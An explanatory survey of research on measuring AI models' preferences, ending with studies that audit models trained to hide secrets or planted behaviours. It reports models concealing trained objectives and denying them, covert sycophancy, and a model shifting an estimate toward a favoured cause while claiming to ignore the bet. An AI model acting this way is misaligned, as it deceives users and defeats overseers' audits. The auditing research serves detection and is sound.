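*Incoherent Values?* compared all seven steps of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question ten times in each order. If a model prefers stronger happiness to weaker happiness, it should pick happiness over a given alternative at least as often when the happiness is stronger. Across 16 model configurations, the models put two steps of the same ladder in the right order 97.3% of the time. But the rate at which they picked the ladder's option over a given alternative rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from the accompanying slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose happiness over saving one alligator from death less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

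A drop from 90% to 80% counts as a failure under this score, but it doesn't create a majority cycle, because that would require the rate to fall below 50%. Chance can also cause failures. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing result with rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. A model with those true rates would fail more than half the time if its 20 answers at each step were independent. The researchers reduced this risk by turning off random sampling, and they report that most choices were close to unanimous.

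Turning off sampling also removes evidence that could help settle the dispute about rankings. A model that would pick A over B in 67% of sampled answers now picks A every time. Condorcet's chatbot has three consistent rankings and the laptop buyer has none, but their choices would then look exactly the same.

Models that ignore the differences between steps can also score well, since a flat line never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, but its average choice rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, scored lowest, at 10.1%. Yet its choices followed a rising curve more closely than those of almost any other model. The researchers read its preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip could lower its score. The slides for *Incoherent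 Values?* present the low score as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas, but a difference in measurement could account for much of that score.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas the failures were concentrated in religion and personal freedom. But noise could also produce this pattern if near-ties are more common in some topics. Also, only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

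The study's results conflict with the claim that consistency grows with a model's size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. But for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered the score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

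*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports the original claim with a different measure. Across 20 models, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles when choosing between Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of the trend comes from weak models with a strong position bias. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora. On GDPval, a set of work tasks, it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Both studies can be right, because a model may rank a fixed list consistently but respond erratically when one item on it changes.

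### Preferences in dollars

Asking for amounts of money can test for inconsistency that several rankings can't explain. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for the most that this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

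A model's separate valuations of two offers should agree with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $180 for a room that costs $100, and up to $260 for one that costs $150. The first offer leaves a surplus of $80 and the second a surplus of $110. The second room could therefore cost $30 more and still be as good an offer as the first, and the model's direct comparison should match this.

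This remains true on average if the model switches between several consistent sets of values. Suppose that half the time it values the rooms at $180 and $260, and half the time at $220 and $200. Its direct comparisons are then +$30 and −$70, which average −$20. Its average valuations are $200 and $230, which leave surpluses of $100 and $80, and the difference is again −$20. Choices can form cycles when a model mixes several rankings, because a choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Dollar amounts do, so the average comparison still matches the difference between the average surpluses, provided that the model uses each set of values as often for one kind of question as for the other.

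Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. For five of the six models, no single set of values fitted the answers in any of nine groups of questions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a single set in four of the nine. Even the best-fitting values left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Direct comparisons of offers differed significantly from those implied by separate valuations in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the two methods clearly favoured different offers.

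Neither random sampling nor a fixed mixture of consistent values can explain these results, so the kind of question must have changed the answers. The study used only one wording for each kind, so its results don't show whether the wording or the task caused the change. The researchers also tested models' judgments about somebody else's preferences and assumed that an extra dollar matters equally at every price. They point out that people's stated willingness to pay depends on how a question is framed, and that nobody has yet given people the same test.

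*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows its checks from economists who survey people about public goods. It had models vote on a tax-funded watershed programme. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Those votes are consistent, but they can't be used to tell how much the model values the programme. At that price, Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed a different check. In five of eight comparisons, they valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it.

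### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

Economists can test a set of purchases for every possible contradiction. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids a chain of such preferences from leading back to its start if any purchase in the chain cost more than the next bundle would have. Afriat proved in 1967 that a shopper's choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem and similar ones to evaluate and train language models.

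Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Model buys | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had $2 left, so its choice reveals a preference for Monday's bundle. Its choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference. To measure how serious the contradiction is, the tester counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of the budget. The contradiction persists for any e above 0.8, so the choices score 0.8 on the *critical cost efficiency index*, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

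Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, better than people. Andrews notes that the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which leaves fewer chances for a contradiction. The method is also attractive because it needs no human judgments, only the model's answers to synthetic problems.

The penalty measures inconsistency without identifying its source. If each purchase came from a different but consistent utility function, the pooled purchases could be inconsistent, just as noisy ones are. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since a retiree and a student have no reason to buy the same things. This removes disagreement between roles, though the model could still switch between rankings within a single role.

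A low penalty also doesn't indicate whether the preferences are good, as Andrews stresses. A model that always spent its whole budget on apples would get a perfect score. If it chose apples only because they came first in the list, a tester could discover this by describing the same problem in several ways and pooling the answers, which Andrews also recommends.

### When a pair of options has no answer

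All of these tests assume that the respondent has an answer to each question. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines that assumption for people, who often have to say how an automated system should make decisions. It models a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks the possible decision rules, and calls this *internal pluralism*. Unlike in the mixture of rankings, all the priorities apply at once, and the person may be unable to settle a conflict between them.

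Some priorities concern how a rule treats all cases together, so a question about one case can't capture them. Suppose someone wants two towns to receive equal shares of a scarce medicine. If asked which town should get the next dose, they can't answer without knowing where the other doses went, and may pick each town half the time. A utility fitted to these answers will give both towns the same value. A rule that sends every dose to one town fits that utility perfectly, although the person wanted to avoid this outcome. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind at all, even to a questioner who suspects they exist.

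Forced choices also hide the difference between conflict and indifference. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may be torn between family and numbers, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag may not care. Both might answer at random, but a small improvement to one option would settle only the indifferent person's choice. For example, they would choose the bag if it held a $10 note, but the person who was torn would still be torn if there were 1,001 strangers.

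That matters for the ladder tests because a respondent who is torn between a ladder's option and the alternative may stay torn at every step, even while preferring each step to the one below. If they answered at random, with 20 answers at each of seven steps, the share choosing the ladder's option would almost certainly fall somewhere along the ladder, and the test would record their values as incoherent.

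Flanigan and Si show that standard random utility models, including Bradley–Terry, are the special case in which every priority can be applied one case at a time and conflict amounts to noise. In their simulations, when people resolved conflicts differently from the learner's model, errors were large on some measures and modest on others. Letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed, even when they could not say whether they were torn or indifferent.

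## Whether elicited preferences predict what a model does

A utility function fitted to a model's answers can predict how the model will answer more questions of the same kind, but it may not predict anything else. Economists have the same problem with people, so they distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when nothing depends on the answer, from *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people choose. Someone who tells a survey that they would pay extra for green electricity may still sign up for the cheapest tariff. From 2025, researchers looked for a similar gap in language models, first by asking more detailed questions and then by giving models tasks.

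### General principles and detailed scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle, then described specific cases in which the principle favours one of two options. Their 23 base questions cover topics including morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity. One is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person or, in some versions, two.

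They asked each model ten paraphrases of each base question, and compared how often it endorsed the principle with how often it picked the matching option in the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine out of ten paraphrases but follows it in four out of ten scenarios, the deviation is 0.5. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of this could be chance. A model that answered at random would show an average deviation of about 0.18 between two batches of ten answers, because the measure ignores the sign of each difference. Some base questions also don't closely match their scenarios. One asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while its scenario casts the model as Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model can describe what most people do and choose differently for Peter without contradicting itself. It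 can also consistently accept one death to save five people but not to save two.

Other studies from 2025 used similar designs. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their chosen actions. Liu, Ghate and colleagues generated scenarios in which two values conflict. According to *Mind the Gap*, the models shifted from "protective" values, such as harmlessness, towards "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they could respond freely instead of picking one of two options.

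LitmusValues, by Chiu, Wang and colleagues, ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They took 1,040 yes/no questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each into ten detailed dilemmas. A model's choices count as wins for some values and losses for others, and these wins and losses determine each value's Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

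*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that Gu and colleagues' scenarios reveal no preference, because the cases are hypothetical and the model has no reason to think it faces a real choice. The same objection applies to the other scenario studies, but it is weaker where the answer is itself the behaviour of interest. In one of Gu and colleagues' items, the model says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse. Models also choose pronouns for nurses in ordinary writing, so this answer is a small sample of their real behaviour. However, the item doesn't offer "they", so a model can't avoid the stereotype by choosing a neutral pronoun.

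### Letting the model stay neutral

*Mind the Gap* tests how much of the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices comes from forcing them to pick an answer. It asked 24 models the LitmusValues questions with and without the neutral answers "equal preference" and "depends". It compared each model's stated ranking of the 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

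| Abstract questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Neutral answers explain the second row. Models gave them to roughly half or more of the abstract questions, so the stated ranking rests only on pairs where the model chose a side without being forced to. When forced to choose on the other pairs, a model may pick almost arbitrarily, which adds noise to the ranking. More capable models also had higher correlations in this condition (0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score), a trend that did not appear in the other two.

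The correlation in the third row collapses partly because *Mind the Gap* leaves neutral replies out of both rankings, and some Mistral models stayed neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas. If a model is neutral in 98% of them, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values, and those 60 may be unusual cases. A correlation near zero therefore shows that many models avoid taking a side when they can, not that they act against their values. They stay neutral even though a detailed dilemma leaves fewer relevant details open than an abstract question does.

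The better format for predicting behavior depends on the situation. An agent in the middle of a task often has to choose one action or another, so a forced-choice question is closer to what it faces. A chatbot can usually decline to take sides, so a forced choice would misrepresent how it normally responds.

### Working out costs from decisions

The scenario studies compare a principle with a choice, and it isn't always clear what choice the principle implies. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid this problem by using medical decisions in which preferences take the form of numbers. The model reads a patient's details and diagnoses the illness, rules it out or defers the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimates the probability p that the patient is ill. If a false alarm costs F, a missed illness costs M and deferring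 costs D, the expected costs are

- diagnose the illness: (1 − p)F
- rule it out: pM
- defer: D

Suppose that F = 1, M = 4 and D = 0.5. Ruling out the illness has the lowest expected loss when 4p is less than 0.5, or p is below 12.5%. Diagnosing it has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p is less than 0.5, or p is above 50%. The model should defer when p is between these values. A researcher who sees a model switch at 12.5% and 50% can infer F, M and D, or at least their ratios. Because real choices are noisy, Yamin and colleagues estimate them with a Bradley–Terry model extended to three options.

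They also asked each model what costs it would use, in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probability estimates, implied the decision the model actually made.

| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
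| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning and had three possible decisions, its statements about how bad each mistake would be predicted its decisions less accurately than picking at random. The models typically exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm.

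The last column has a built-in advantage, because the researchers fitted those costs to the decisions they were trying to match. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the medical settings. Any set of costs that assigns almost no cost to deferring will match such a model, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model weighed one error against another.

The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the model deferred less often, as though deferring had a higher cost. In every case, GPT-5 with high reasoning then made the choice its newly fitted costs predicted. The costs therefore describe a model under a particular prompt, much as the utilities in the earlier experiments depended on the model's task.

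Telling a model which values to adopt only partly works. When Yamin and colleagues specified the costs in the prompt, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many undershot or overshot the target. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a quarter of the ratios moved in the wrong direction. *Mind the Gap* gave models their own stated ranking of the 16 values as an instruction before the dilemmas. This often made their choices agree less with the ranking, and consistently did so for Claude models.

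Economic games are another way to compare answers with decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to elicitation questions, then uses them to predict the outcomes of games that affect the player's payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The comparison uses only the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently for the model's own payoff.

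### Making the model do what it picks

*AI Revealed Preferences* moves from asking to doing. Its 20 models, from ten developers, had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out in the same reply. There were three experiments:

1. The model chose between a short and a long version of the same task, with the long one always twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms.
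2. The model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora and fell into nine categories. The researchers added a tenth category, "leisure", by letting models write whatever they liked and then having a model invent questions that would prompt similar texts.
3. The model chose between two of the GDPval work tasks, which come from 44 occupations.

In the first experiment, models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed equally long answers. A simple preference for brevity can't explain this difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

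In the second, nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked near the bottom for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 Elo points, which means that a model would pick the favourite about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. These questions rated 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model choosing between the two would pick the other question 86% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, meaning that the model avoids having to disappoint people but doesn't flatter them.

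In the third, professional and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Models agreed less about industries than about question categories (the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for question categories).

A more ordinary explanation for the leisure result is that models may pick those questions because the answers come easily, since the researchers built the questions backwards from text that models already produce readily. A language model also wrote these questions, while people wrote the others, and the same experiments show that models favour well-written questions. The researchers tried to copy Quora's casual style, but some difference may remain.

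Position bias was a serious problem in the third experiment. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. The researchers randomised the order and estimated the bias separately from the preferences, so the bias did not systematically favour any task. But if a model takes the first option 257 times out of 258 when two tasks are equally attractive, its choices are very weak evidence of which it prefers. Models that reasoned before answering had much weaker biases, averaging 101 points compared with 417 for the others.

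### Whether doing the task is a cost

*AI Revealed Preferences* compares its design to experiments in which people receive what they choose, so that choosing honestly is in their interest. The comparison is imperfect because economists who pay their participants already know that people want money, whereas the tedium experiment is meant to test whether a model minds writing out 160 Roman numerals instead of 80. Assuming that it does would be circular. Longer replies use more electricity and computing time, but the developer or customer pays for those. The model also names its choice on the first line, before it has done the work.

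The contrast between tedious and creative tasks also doesn't show whether the model dislikes tedium. A model that disliked tedium would produce this contrast, but so would one that had learned from human writing that people given a choice of chores take the shorter one. The researchers use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, and their evidence supports that. Anyone who lets a model choose its own work can expect it to make similar choices, whether or not it finds the work unpleasant.

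Trade-offs would be better evidence that a model gives something up to satisfy a preference. A researcher could have the model choose between writing ten Roman numerals and ten metaphors, then keep adding metaphors until it switched to the numerals. If the model would write 40 metaphors to avoid ten numerals, the researcher could measure what it gave up in extra words, but would still have to show that words matter to the model.

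Another complication in the GDPval experiment is that the researchers cut off every reply after 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, to save money. The models didn't know this, so they chose as if they would have to finish the assignment, though they never had to.

*Social Priors* (2026) reuses the instruction from the tedium experiment and improves the design by showing every pair of tasks in both orders and letting the model opt out, with the utility of opting out fixed at zero. Without that option, a ranking looks the same whether the model would happily do both tasks or would rather do neither. The paper also varies who benefits from the work: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody.

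Anthropic reports similar tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These tests include only Claude models, so they can show how preferences change from one Claude model to the next, but not which preferences are unique to Claude. The agreement between the 20 models suggests that other models share many of them. A test on five broad features would also miss a preference as specific as an aversion to real estate.

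### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Users usually set a model's tasks, so the question is whether the model's preferences affect how it responds. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They had five leading models, which they don't name, compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. They then checked whether the resulting ranking showed up in separate conversations that never told the model to act on its preferences.

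| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences, across five models |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 of the recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | −0.24 to 0.64 |

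The results for advice are strong but not surprising, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. The results still matter in practice, because someone who asks a chatbot where to donate may well get its preferences as advice.

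The refusals are stronger evidence, because the prompt didn't tell the model to treat recipients differently. Slama and colleagues repeated each request up to 100 times until they got a usable answer, and counted the attempts. Models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower. When both recipients in a pair ranked low, the number of attempts rose by more than the two separate effects combined. In three of the models, the reasons for refusing also differed. Nearly all refusals for the best-liked recipients included the reason that giving is a personal decision, compared with only 51% to 61% for the least-liked. Part of this could be because training has made a model cautious about controversial organisations, so that it both ranks them low and avoids advising on them, without either causing the other.

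The pattern does not hold consistently for accuracy. Slama and colleagues told each model that correct answers to yes/no questions about a passage would win money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship. A correlation of 0.64 reflects only the order of the recipients, so the differences in accuracy can still be small. With more than 9,000 questions per recipient, even a gap of about one percentage point can be distinguished from chance. On longer tasks that required using tools or solving security challenges, they found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

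### The incentive test

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests performance more directly. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: people saved from different religions, people saved from different countries, animals saved, and political policies. Thurstonian utilities fitted to each model's choices in each area predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the standard of the earlier studies.

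The models then took part in an imaginary competition, in which they wrote essays, grant abstracts or reports on technical failures, or translated from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the same area from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two texts in both orders, without knowing which outcome each text was written for, and decided by majority. There were 8,400 comparisons.

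A result near 50% could simply mean that the judges can't detect differences in quality, or that models can't vary the quality of their work. The researchers therefore ran three more contrasts with the same tasks. One urged the model to do well because the competition was important, another called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and the third attached a harmful outcome to winning. The percentages below exclude ties.

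| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so if preferred outcomes improve the work at all, the average effect is small. They produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28. Text length shows the same pattern as the judges' assessments. Urging made essays 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 and 1.6 words, respectively.

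Several obvious explanations don't fit the results. The effect did not grow with the gap in utility, as it should have if the outcomes had been too similar in value. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. And the models were not already doing their best, because urging them improved their work where a highly ranked outcome had not.

Other objections are harder to dismiss. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcomes save lives, so a person might write just as carefully for them as for the high-ranked ones. The researchers partly answer this by comparing outcomes with a contest that had no stated prize. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people made no difference. But the models may not have treated the prize as real. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, says it is hard to tell an AI that lives depend on an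 essay and remain realistic. The reply is that more explicit prompts risk revealing what the researchers want, which would change the model's behaviour for a different reason.

Telling a model "do your best" also differs in kind from offering it a prize, because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Its success shows that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, but not that anything motivates the models the way a prize motivates a person. Of the consequences in the experiment, only the harmful outcomes clearly affected quality, and the researchers chose them because developers had probably trained models to avoid such things. Even after the researchers removed the outright refusals, the weaker texts may have been partial refusals.

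### Why choices can be stable when effort is not

The two kinds of test require different things of a model. In a choice between tasks, the prompt contains both options, and the model only has to give the letter of the one it rates higher. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds information in the activations of two open-weight models that predicts these choices and changes with them when the prompt gives the model a different character. If a model computes something like a rating for each task, we would expect it to choose consistently.

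The contest gives the model only one outcome, so it has nothing to choose between. For its rating of that outcome to affect the essay, a higher rating would have to improve hundreds of separate word choices. Ordinary training doesn't obviously create such a link. Developers reward good answers whatever the subject, so training favors writing well for every cause over writing better for the causes the model ranks highly.

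People do have that link, because effort tires them and they have to decide where to use it. Suppose extra care raises a writer's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The care then adds 0.2 units of expected utility if winning is worth 2 units, and 0.05 if winning is worth 0.5. If the effort itself lowers the writer's utility by 0.1, the writer will take extra care only for the better prize. But a writer who doesn't mind the effort at all will take extra care for both, and the contest will show no difference even though the writer cares about the outcome.

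So equal effort alone doesn't prove that a model lacks preferences about the outcomes. But a writer who cared about the prize and lost nothing by trying harder would have done their best without urging, and these models did not. They may not recognise that they could do better until they are prompted to try. The simpler explanation is that the ranking they give when asked doesn't affect how well they write.

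If the difference between choosing and trying is what matters, preferences should reappear wherever the model can bring about an outcome just by choosing what to say. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports several such cases. In one, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but mentions a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold will send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side to a bad cause. The model can favour the good cause by writing a different number, without working harder. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one transcript, where the good cause needed a number below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

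In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked each model to rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to settle an argument by picking one of two activities at random. Across five configurations of GPT, Gemini and Claude models, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. The correlation fell to about zero when the model could use a coin-flipping tool. The models may have been picking what they thought the user would enjoy, since their ratings of that were similar to their ratings of their own preferences. For most models, however, their own stated preferences predicted the choices better.

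One of Betley and colleagues' experiments does seem to show preferences affecting effort. They told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. All the models they tested made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most persistent when they could choose the recipient. In 68% of Gemini's runs in that condition, it was still trying when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

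This is harder to reconcile with the contest, but persistence, unlike quality, depends on a series of separate choices. After each error, the model either tries again or stops, so a slight leaning can add up to a large difference over dozens of errors. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and left out runs in which the model refused to send the money. A model with doubts about a recipient might still try to pay, then stop after the first few errors. To separate reluctance from enthusiasm, the researchers would have to use only recipients that the model is willing to pay and measure its ranking of them beforehand, as the contest did.

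## Checking recovered rules against rules already known

A rule that predicts a model's answers to new questions can still be wrong, because a simple rule misapplied in a few cases can produce the same replies as a more complicated one. To find out how often a questioning method gets the rule right, researchers have to test it where they already know the answer. They can train a rule into a model and have someone else look for it. They can also ask the model to state a rule and compare the statement with its measured behaviour, or check the recovered rules against those the developer has published.

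### Planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The *Taboo* model gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.
- The *side constraint* model receives an ordinary request along with a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. It obeys the instruction but won't reveal it.
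- The *user gender* model answers as though every user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), and says it doesn't know the user's gender.

The secret word and the gender never appeared in the training text, so the models had to infer them from examples. To check that the training had worked, Cywiński and colleagues gave the models tasks that required the secret. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret.

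A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and for the user gender model it only had to choose between two answers. The models mostly refused to answer direct questions, and the refusals revealed nothing about the secret. Two other techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side constraint and user gender models. In one, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and the model continued it. In the other, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. Both techniques need only text, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them.

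Neither technique worked well on the Taboo model, because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Tools that read the models' activations usually helped, but less than the two text techniques. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations contain little trace of the secret.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

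Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with an automated investigator, whereas earlier studies had used people. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the objective. But people can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, while a language model can start afresh each time.

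AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to users from Anthropic. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To plant a behaviour, the researchers used either example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which it appeared. To prevent confessions, they trained the model on evasive answers, and in half the versions they also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

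The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model and then listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched that behaviour. Each figure in this table is an average over 16 attempts on every model.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
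| User messages written by the target model, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the investigator chose, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altered activations intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques were useless without a helper to generate varied prompts. One reason is that the investigator often neglected them. It never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A technique's value therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions.

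Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours planted with documents when the model had only learned evasive answers. It found 22.2% of those planted with conversations when training had also penalised confessions. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Reading or altering activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing.

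Ordinary chat can miss behaviours that appear only under a specific condition. Using chat alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic. Having the model write user messages revealed this condition, because many of its imaginary users said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then tried the condition and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

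Even with good evidence, the investigator could fail to think of the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour makes a model drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The learning algorithms of the 1980s avoided this problem because they started with a list of candidate rules.

Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real audit, where someone would still have to work out which guess is correct. The investigator would also produce ten guesses for a model with nothing planted in it, so these success rates don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

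### Asking a model to state its own rule

A researcher can ask the model directly what rule it follows, instead of asking it about cases. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They showed models strings of words labelled true or false, then asked for the rule. On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%.

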